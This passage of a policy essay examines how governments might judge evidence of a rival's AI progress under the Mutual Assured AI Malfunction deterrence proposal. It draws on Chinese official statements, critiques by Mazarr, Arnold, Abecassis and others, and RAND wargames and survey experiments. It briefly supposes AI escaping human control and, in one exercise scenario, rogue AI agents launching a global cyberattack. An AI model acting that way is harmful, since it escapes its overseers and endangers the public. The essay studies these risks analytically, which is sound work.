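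A government with Chen's priorities might respond to different indicators than Americans would expect. American researchers who worry about loss of control look for signs that AI is improving itself. A Chinese minister who worries about cyberattacks and subversion could see a serious threat in a hacking model that an American company regards as a product with safeguards. Washington might then miss the danger that its own releases were provoking a response.

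Other Chinese officials have considered loss of control. The day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator released guidance that named it as a core risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that Americans were describing. Brian Tse, who runs a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told AFP in a report published by Hürriyet Daily News that his government treats AI as "a general-purpose technology, not a 'god-in-a-box'". He also said that jumps in capability, recent incidents and the automation of AI development had made the issue more urgent.

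The official reaction to American warnings was much less sympathetic. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a Cold War manual for holding China back, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). The essay gave grounds for this criticism, since it asked for tighter chip controls against China. But a warning can be correct even when the person giving it has an interest in how it is received, as Churchill's warning to Stalin was in 1941.

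The strongest Chinese statement came on November 16, when the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects reactions to it. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a publication. But the journal did not call for slowing down, and it may have been expressing its own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand its phrase *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". An American analyst who knew only one translation could easily be too sure of what the article meant.

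Chinese companies talk about AI self-improvement with more enthusiasm than American ones. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI, meaning AI that matches people on a wide range of tasks, but not superintelligence. That could explain why talk of self-improvement sounds less alarming in Beijing than in San Francisco. It could also mean that a Chinese company would approach the level of self-improvement that frightens Americans without considering it especially dangerous, and so would see no reason to hide it.

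In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI, and described the Chinese debate as clear-eyed. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's security services, was more worried. He wrote on the front page of a Party school newspaper, also in late November, that threats to national security were becoming harder to identify because they now involved algorithms and data as well as physical objects. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he proposed a national network that would use AI to combine information from across the government and detect technological, cyber, financial and biological threats in real time. He also told officials to prepare for the worst case. The KGB gave its officers a similar task in RYAN, and they sent Moscow alarming reports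 that they did not believe themselves.

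## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: what evidence would justify sabotage

Fu's proposed network would collect evidence of danger, but officials would still have to decide what to do about it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had already proposed threatening sabotage in response to a rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

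MAIM is both a forecast that powerful states will threaten sabotage, whether or not anyone advises it, and a recommendation that governments make these threats clearer and less likely to start a war.

### From a rival's lead to a threat of sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines an "intelligence recursion" as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. A country with a lead of only months could pull far ahead of everyone else if its AI systems began designing their successors at machine speed.

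Such a lead would threaten other states whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI. If it kept control, it could develop weapons that nobody could match, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control, the AI itself could threaten everyone, including the leading state's allies. Promises of good behavior would not help much, because an overwhelmingly powerful state could break them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for example, that Russia would take comfort in an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

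Governments that reason this way would rather attack a project early than wait for it to succeed. According to the paper, they could do so because advanced AI depends on large datacenters that are hard to hide, laboratories with weak security and a fragile supply of specialized chips. The possible responses form an escalation ladder from covert interference to open attacks on datacenters to wider hostilities.

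A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race for dominance, since it would be spending a fortune on a project that would probably fail. David Abecassis analyzes this mechanism in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which imposes a penalty even if the action succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, although the highest steps of its escalation ladder would also punish.

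Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, but a state that follows MAIM acts before the danger arrives. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the Cold War arrangement, which was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison with nuclear deterrence as a teaching aid, and that their case depends on features of AI.

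### What a leader would have to know

In 1941 Stalin could count the German divisions on his border but had to guess what Hitler meant to do with them. For a leader considering sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival's intentions matter less, since superintelligence would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but the rival's AI capabilities are much harder to see than an army. The leader would have to answer at least five questions.

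| Question | Why the evidence may not answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the rival's AI doing research without people? | Companies automate research gradually, and their own staff disagree about how far they have got |
| Would this lead to dominance or loss of control? | Neither has ever happened |
| How much time is left? | Estimates for a recursion range from days to years |
| Would sabotage work? | Developers can rebuild, or resume from a saved copy of the model |
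| How would the rival respond? | A nuclear power might treat sabotage as the start of a war |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a datacenter that only runs consumer services. They also expect the threat of sabotage to pressure rivals into accepting inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spies alone. But they do not specify how probable the danger must be, or what evidence is needed, to justify an attack.

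Later clarifications of MAIM are mostly about which activities are dangerous. The original paper's appendix lists "critical capabilities" such as sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were building the next generation on their own, "disruption would clearly be warranted". MAIM therefore has a rough definition of what would justify sabotage, but no standard for how sure a leader should be that it is happening. Criminal law has both, since it defines theft and also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone of it.

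### Why sabotage needs better evidence than an alert

Leaders who expect a surprise attack can usually prepare their defenses by dispersing aircraft, manning fortifications or calling up reserves. If the warning turns out to be wrong, they have mostly lost money and tired their troops. Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 even led to some lasting improvements. A defensive alert can provoke an enemy, as Stalin feared, but the enemy still has to choose to attack.

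Under MAIM, the response to a warning is an attack. A government that sabotaged a rival's project by mistake would destroy harmless property, and possibly kill people, in a country that might be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would also give the rival a reason to hide its next project. A false positive would therefore do far more harm than an unnecessary alert. The invasion of Iraq is a closer precedent than such an alert, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

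Sabotage could also destroy the evidence that it was a mistake. After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators could search the country and establish that it had no stockpiles of banned weapons. But if a state disabled a rival's project and no superintelligence appeared, the attacking state's leaders could claim to have prevented it, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. They might then attack the next suspicious project with unjustified confidence.

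Mazarr proposes a defensive response called Resilient Equilibrium, in which Washington and Beijing would watch each other closely, keep up in AI development, protect their infrastructure against cyberattacks and other AI-enabled threats, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. Governments could take many of these measures on weak evidence, because better-protected power grids and hospitals are useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

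But if Hendrycks and his coauthors are right that a lead in AI would give a rival an overwhelming advantage in every kind of weapon, defenses such as a more secure power grid would be no substitute for sabotage. Mazarr prefers defense partly because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with no moment at which one state could impose its will on the rest. People who expect sudden domination will demand less proof before acting than those who share Mazarr's view, because they see much greater harm in waiting.

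### The fear of acting too soon

Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest account of the problem of evidence in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In his example of a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington then activates its plans for sabotage, and China may retaliate. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a Chinese laboratory's adoption of a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

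Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips, computing power and datacenters are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much, as DeepSeek's R1 demonstrated.
- A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can detect and interpret it.
- Many laboratories are working on advanced AI, some of them at several sites.
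- Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its technology, so surveillance can itself raise tensions.

Counting chips causes errors in both directions. A state that relies on it will worry too much about a rival that buys many chips for ordinary business, and too little about one that has learned to do more with fewer.

Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, because a project that looks harmless is safer from sabotage. Reassuring evidence would then be less valuable. If each government assumes that the other is hiding its best work, it would struggle to tell a harmless laboratory from a dangerous one. American analysts misjudged Iraq in 2002 partly because they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, and MAIM would give every government a reason to conceal its progress.

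Each side would also know that the other was afraid. Arnold describes a pre-emptive spiral, in which a government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it decides to attack the rival first. This can happen even if neither government is close to superintelligence.

Soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would scrutinize the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, who later quoted this warning, thinks intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

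A small risk of error would add up if the arrangement lasted. Suppose each of two governments had a 5 percent chance every year of mistaking harmless work for a bid for dominance and attacking it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

If each side had a 1 percent risk of error per year, the chance of at least one error over ten years would be about 18 percent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody becomes more careful after a near miss, so it only illustrates how reliable both intelligence services would have to be.

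### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics in September 2025. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say these problems come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that MAIM helps by adding escalation ladders, talks on thresholds, and eventually inspections, so that a state that would otherwise panic could begin with a mild response and explain what it wanted.

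Adopting MAIM could make a preventive attack easier to order, although Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments can consider such attacks without a theory to encourage them, as the United States did over China's nuclear program. They expect international norms to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects, and they defend sabotage as self-defense against a rival's bid for complete power. That defense works only if the rival is making such a bid. If the evidence is wrong, the attacker has committed the aggression it meant to prevent, and a more permissive norm gives it one less reason to recheck the evidence.

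Their reply is more convincing for MAIM with inspections than for what they call its more minimal forms, which need no new treaties. Inspections could correct a mistaken belief before anyone acted on it. Without them, each government would learn from talks about thresholds what the other feared, but would still have to find out for itself what the other was doing.

The reply also gives too much weight to one kind of evidence. If a rival hardens its AI projects against attack and ignores demands for transparency even after milder escalations, Hendrycks and Khoja write, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a government that had just suffered sabotage would want to protect its laboratories whatever it was doing in them. Suppose a state that was bidding for dominance would harden its projects 90 percent of the time, and one that was merely afraid of theft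 or attack would do so 60 percent of the time. If a leader began by thinking there was a 10 percent chance of a bid, seeing the rival harden its projects should raise this only to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14 percent.

Refusing inspections would be stronger evidence, but Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years and had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM would make a refusal even harder to interpret, because he recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening AI infrastructure to keep the peace. If Washington followed his advice and Beijing believed in MAIM, Beijing could mistake a defensive policy for preparations to dominate.

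### The fear of acting too late, or not at all

Abecassis thinks a government that waited for fully automated research would be reacting at the last possible moment. Little would separate an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He also expects companies to approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude has risen quickly, but no point on the way to 100 percent would be an obvious time to intervene.

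Moving the line earlier would not solve the problem, because even developers, who have more information than a foreign government would, cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model trained to write better code is likely to be better at AI research too. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after training, so even a careful test during training could miss a danger that emerged later.

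Abecassis argues that the proposal to obtain inspections through threats is circular. A state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them, but under MAIM it gains that ability by making the threat. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which he regards as blackmail that rivals would have reason to resist.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who have both worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that governments would act even if they saw the danger. Their paper *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that the world regards training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a datacenter as outrageous. A leader would need to be very confident to overturn that view, and would also have to worry about the response. In 2018 the Trump administration declared that the United States might answer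 a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM is to work as forecast if the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives about a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, about a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance of success. His figures also imply about a 30 percent chance that MAIM fails because China doesn't expect to be left almost powerless, 28 percent because China expects this but doesn't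 cause that much delay, and 17 percent because it does but Washington doesn't back down.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

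The second outcome includes failed sabotage and most of what this history would call a warning–response gap, since China's leaders would believe in the danger and still fail to stop it. The third is the escalation that Mazarr and his colleagues fear. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, and Delaney grants that the premises affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to fight. But the estimates show that a person can take both fears seriously. On Delaney's figures, China would fail to act effectively more often than not, and when it did act, the chance of a dangerous standoff would be two in five.

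Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services already spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on foreign computer systems, and need little excuse to do so. They also think analysts in both countries understand the stakes. This shows that governments could receive a warning and have a plan ready, but not that a leader would use the plan. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence had listening devices in place to use in a crisis, but when one came, it left them switched off for most of it.

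Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. That depends on how quickly a rival notices, and companies can keep a finished model private for months. If a foreign government needed four months to detect a recursion, two to agree on what the evidence meant and two to respond, it would have one month to spare in a nine-month recursion and 16 in a two-year one. A six-month recursion would end before the response was complete. Their answer is therefore weakest if progress is fast, which is when the case for MAIM is most urgent.

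Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either the United States or China would get far enough ahead to dominate the other, because the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability once AI systems were doing the research. This makes the evidence harder to judge, because a rival that looked only slightly ahead could be about to pull away.

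Rehman and colleagues objected that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, since a state that gave up its AI program would lose about as much as one that suffered sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably respond that the threat can still influence how a determined rival proceeds. If a state expects others to attack a recursion but tolerate slower methods, it has a reason to choose the slower methods. But the others must be able to tell from outside which method it is using.

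### Whether ambiguous lines can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence requires a precise red line. American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has never announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, yet Russia probably behaves more cautiously than it would if incursions always went unpunished.

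In both examples, the uncertainty is about the response. Everyone would know that the lights had gone out or that an aircraft had crossed the border. Under MAIM, governments would also be unsure whether the forbidden act had taken place, and a rival cannot avoid a line by being cautious if neither side can tell where its own research stands relative to it. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to vague legal terms such as "reasonable", which still constrain behavior. Courts can apply such terms because a judge hears evidence from both sides and both have to accept the decision. Rival governments have no such judge, and each would decide in secret whether the other had crossed the line.

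Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early sabotage could show a rival that it had crossed a line. This fits badly with their argument that sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify who did it. A covert attack may slow a project down, but the victim may think it was an accident or blame the wrong country, and will not learn which activity to stop. To send a message, the attacker would have to admit to the attack, at least privately, and so accept more risk of retaliation.

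Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power, because states could monitor these far better than research inside a laboratory. Such a rule would also forbid a great deal of harmless activity, since most datacenters that crossed the line would pose no danger of superintelligence at the time. He accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits. But if the states had agreed to the limit beforehand, an inspector would only have to establish that a datacenter was too large, and a leader would not have to guess what its owners were planning.

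### Kreps and the danger of a long wait

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate before AGI arrives, while they are unsure of one another's capabilities, intentions and limits. Her argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania whose contributors disagree about almost every part of the problem. Kreps argues that a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty if governments could observe it. Once AGI arrived, she thinks, it could help leaders simulate crises and foresee how a rival would interpret a move.

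Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But for most of those years both countries had already tested atomic bombs, which suggests that uncertainty might also continue after AGI arrives. She also openly assumes that key governments can see enough test results, computing use and other signs to track progress. If they can, a slower race might be fairly safe too. Her proposals for tracking computing and auditing hardware would reduce the risk of mistaken sabotage at any speed.

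Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that the danger is speed. Companies under pressure test their models for days or weeks, when they sometimes used to hold them back for months, and he expects governments to be similarly careless once AI becomes central to national security. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will have less time to learn how to interpret what they see.

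James Fearon, another contributor, questions whether a rival's lead would threaten survival at all. He argues that AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or build a perfect defense against one, since nobody could test such a plan in advance and the defender could use decoys or other delivery systems. If he is right, a false negative would do much less harm than Hendrycks and his coauthors suppose, and hardly any evidence could justify sabotage. Karl Mueller adds in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might attack to prevent it.

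Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose making the evidence clearer through a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI systems to carry distinguishing features, such as special hardware or digital watermarks. This could help a government avoid attacking a civilian service by mistake. It would help less with the danger that worries Hendrycks, because a company could begin a recursion in an ordinary commercial laboratory without building anything military.

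### Setting the standard in advance

In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading AI systems. He also recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He has separately urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such extreme measures, which could include strikes on Chinese datacenters.

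Stokes is less certain than Hendrycks that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. He is also unsure that anyone would notice when AGI arrived. He divides the competition into phases, in which one state might be close to AGI or might already have it while the other does not, and warns that the phases could blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable".

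Tracking both inputs and performance is better than tracking either alone. American analysts in the 1940s relied on a mistaken estimate of Soviet uranium, and a count of Chinese chips could mislead analysts today in a similar way. Performance tests would correct some of these errors, but only for models that outsiders can run. Stokes's advice to settle what intelligence would be needed addresses the gap left by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. If analysts agreed beforehand on what would count as proof, and on how often the same signs appear in ordinary commercial work, they would find it harder to lower the standard in a crisis or to keep raising it indefinitely.

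Stokes also thinks Washington should prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This would require much less foresight, because a government that waited to steal a finished system would have better evidence that the system existed. Theft would leave the rival's project running, but one defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, still counted stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. However, theft would do nothing about an AI that its developers could not control, and it might come too late if the leading state had already used its advantage.

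Rehearsing an intervention also carries some risk. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about AGI crises that RAND had already begun running, but an official exercise on attacking Chinese datacenters would be riskier. NATO's rehearsal in 1983 put Soviet forces on alert. If Beijing learned that Washington was practicing sabotage, it might take the exercise as preparation for a real attack, and it could not easily check whether it was.

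## Exercises and experiments: how officials act on uncertain reports

No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project for fear of superintelligence, so the closest evidence on how officials would decide comes from exercises and survey experiments. In an exercise, a group discusses an invented crisis and recommends a response. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story and compare their answers.

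### RAND's Two Moonshots

RAND's exercises imitate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where senior officials agree on advice for the American president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and participants choose among options that, in the scenario, their staffs have prepared. Predd and colleagues published the results of six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots, in October 2025.

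In the first turn, participants read reports from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support. The intelligence reports described a plan, and a government can sincerely intend to build AGI in a year and fail. The company knew far more about its own system, but it had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted help.

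Rich Girven, who introduced the series on RAND's behalf, writes that sessions last two hours and that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders have taken part. So not everyone who played a cabinet member worked in government. At that point RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios and logged more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about

1,400 / (52 × 2) ≈ 13

people in each session. If Two Moonshots was typical, its six runs drew on the views of about 80 people.

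The participants found that they had to judge whether China's timeline was realistic and whether the company really had AGI, technical questions they were poorly placed to answer. They wanted the government to be able to follow advanced AI at home and abroad, and to find out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. They also wanted an agreed way for the government to work with AI companies.

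Many of their other proposals would have sped up American AI. Participants often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A Chinese analyst could easily mistake this desire to go faster for an American bid for dominance. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would instead recommend threatening China's project.

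All the groups had the same scenario, but participants disagreed about how far to go, mostly because of what they believed about AGI:

| Belief | Response that participants favored |
|---|---|
| AGI gives the first country a lasting advantage | More aggressive measures, fast enough to require bypassing the government's usual procedures |
| Falling behind China is a greater threat than AI itself | Countering Chinese progress or accelerating American progress |
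| Unsafe AI is the greater threat | An understanding with China, even at the cost of some American advantage |

Participants' estimates of the time available depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China. Better intelligence about the Chinese program would not have settled these disagreements, because they were about what AGI would do once someone had it.

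The exercise cannot establish that the beliefs caused the aggressiveness, because a participant who already wanted to confront China might have adopted the belief that justified it. To separate these explanations, RAND would have had to assign groups at random to different briefings, for example telling half of them that an AGI lead would last only months.

Six runs are also too few to estimate how often officials would choose a drastic response. If one group in five would recommend sabotage, there would still be a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) that none of the six did. Discussions like these are better for learning which questions officials ask and which disagreements they cannot resolve.

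### Other exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. Participants did not doubt the danger, but they did not know who was behind the attack. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Retaliating against China, for instance, would make it harder to get Chinese help against an AI that nobody controlled. Participants asked for faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Several of these measures would be useful whoever the attacker was.

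Participants in two 2026 exercises had more real authority. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The simulated governments had to rely on what the AI's developer chose to tell them. A foreign intelligence service would usually know even less, since a developer has no obligation to tell it anything.

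The other exercise, described in *Red Kraken* from the Washington think tank CSIS, took place on July 21, 2026. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the U.S. government against an AI agent that played China's. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The legislators had to decide where to put their defenses, and a mistake could waste money or leave something exposed. They did not have to decide whether an ambiguous report justified an attack.

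Players came closest to that decision in Intelligence Rising, a board game about the race to advanced AI in which teams usually play AI companies and governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states would consider such attacks even without a theory that encourages them.

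The game is weaker evidence about how often real governments would attack. Its developers relied on facilitators' memories of dozens of games. They had also designed it partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which gave players good reason to take the danger seriously. Players also knew that nobody would die if they started a war.

### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Intelligence agencies usually express uncertainty in words, as the American agencies did in their 2002 estimate on Iraq. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Defenders of this practice commonly argue that numbers make a guess look like a measurement, so leaders might act on it too readily. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this argument on 407 national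 security professionals at two American military colleges. About three-fifths were active-duty American officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. The rest were American civilian officials and foreign officers.

In the first experiment, participants read invented stories about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the odds in words such as "likely" or in percentages, and randomly made the odds in each story good, middling or poor. Participants then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. At the second college, participants read only the middling version of the hostage story. Paid online volunteers also read the full set of stories.

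The table shows how much support for acting changed when people saw percentages instead of words. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the format had no effect.

| Participants | Story | Change in support | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 at the National War College | All versions of all stories | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| 208 at the National War College | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 | 0.03 |
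| 199 at Air University | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,458 online volunteers | All versions of all stories | −0.45 | Below 0.001 |

Nobody became more willing to act because the odds came as percentages, at least not consistently, which is a serious problem for the usual defense of vague words. The opposite claim, that numbers make officials more cautious, has weaker support. Among the War College participants, only one of the nine combinations of story and odds gave a statistically significant result. If the format had no effect at all, the chance of at least one such result in nine independent comparisons would be

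1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 percent.

But the Air University group read the same version of the story and responded almost identically, so the caution about the hostage rescue is probably real. The officials barely reacted to the format in the drone and aid stories.

The hostage story may have worked differently because it contained a calculation. Analysts thought there was a 65 percent chance that the hostages were at the suspected compound, and officers thought there was an 80 percent chance of rescuing them alive if they were, so the chance of a successful rescue was 0.65 × 0.80 = 52 percent, or about even. A reader who saw only "likely" and "very likely" could easily think the mission would probably succeed. A leader considering sabotage would have to multiply more probabilities: that the rival's project is real, that it is dangerous, and that the sabotage would work. Friedman and colleagues do not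 know whether numbers made people think more carefully or simply made them reluctant to act on numerical judgments.

At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11 out of seven when people saw percentages. Support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, but the group still leaned toward it. Whether more patience is good depends on the decision. On October 5, 1973, waiting for better evidence delayed Israel's call-up of its reservists, but a government that waits before sabotaging a laboratory may discover that it is harmless.

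The second experiment was about the people who write the estimates. The War College group and another online sample answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether Syria's president would be dead or living abroad within six months. Half the participants gave percentages and half chose among seven phrases. The researchers graded the answers with Brier scores, where lower is better. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Giving 90 percent to a false statement scores 0.81, and giving it 70 percent scores 0.49.

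Officials who used percentages did 14 percent worse on average, because they gave more extreme answers and were too often wrong. The least accurate officials accounted for most of this gap. Among those who scored better than the median, the difference was not statistically significant. Using numbers may therefore make leaders more careful in reading estimates but make some analysts too confident in writing them. A warning that an overconfident analyst put at 95 percent could persuade a cautious leader to act when "likely" would not have.

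Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied how 1,894 national security officials assessed uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Earlier research on real intelligence estimates found that analysts were, if anything, too cautious, so the overconfidence in these surveys may be less of a problem in professional work.

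However, researchers can only check these judgments against known answers. If an analyst says there is a 70 percent chance that a rival's AI will soon improve itself without human help, they can't grade that estimate until it happens or clearly fails to happen. An analyst who has learned to assess election results or economic growth more accurately may be no better at assessing a rival's AI.

### Support for preventive strikes

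Other surveys have asked about preventive action, which Friedman's experiments did not include. In experiments that the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published in 2013, members of the public in Britain and the United States read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Support for a strike on its nuclear sites was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States if the country was a democracy. If people judge AI projects similarly, Americans would want less proof before attacking a Chinese laboratory than before attacking an allied one doing the same work.

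In a 2013 experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that people responded to stated probabilities even when the choice was drastic. They asked Americans to consider an Al Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb, and varied the chance that a conventional strike would destroy it. When that chance fell from 90 to 45 percent, while the chance for a nuclear strike stayed at 90 percent, the share who preferred the nuclear strike rose from about a fifth to about half.

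These probabilities concerned whether an attack would work, not whether the danger was real. A leader who reads an ambiguous report about a rival's AI would have to judge both. To study that decision, researchers could tell some officials that a rival had a 30 percent chance of being close to superintelligence, tell others 60 or 90 percent, and ask whether they would support sabotage. They would also need to vary the expected retaliation, since neither the country in the first survey nor Al Qaeda could yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

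### Closer to 2003 than to 1941 or 1973?

The RAND participants who expected a lasting first-mover advantage thought being wrong about China would do so much harm that they were willing to act quickly on uncertain evidence. They were closer to the American leaders of 2003 than to Stalin in 1941 or the Israeli cabinet in October 1973, who disbelieved the warnings they received. Participants who feared AI itself more than China also took the warning seriously, but wanted to use it to reach an understanding with Beijing.

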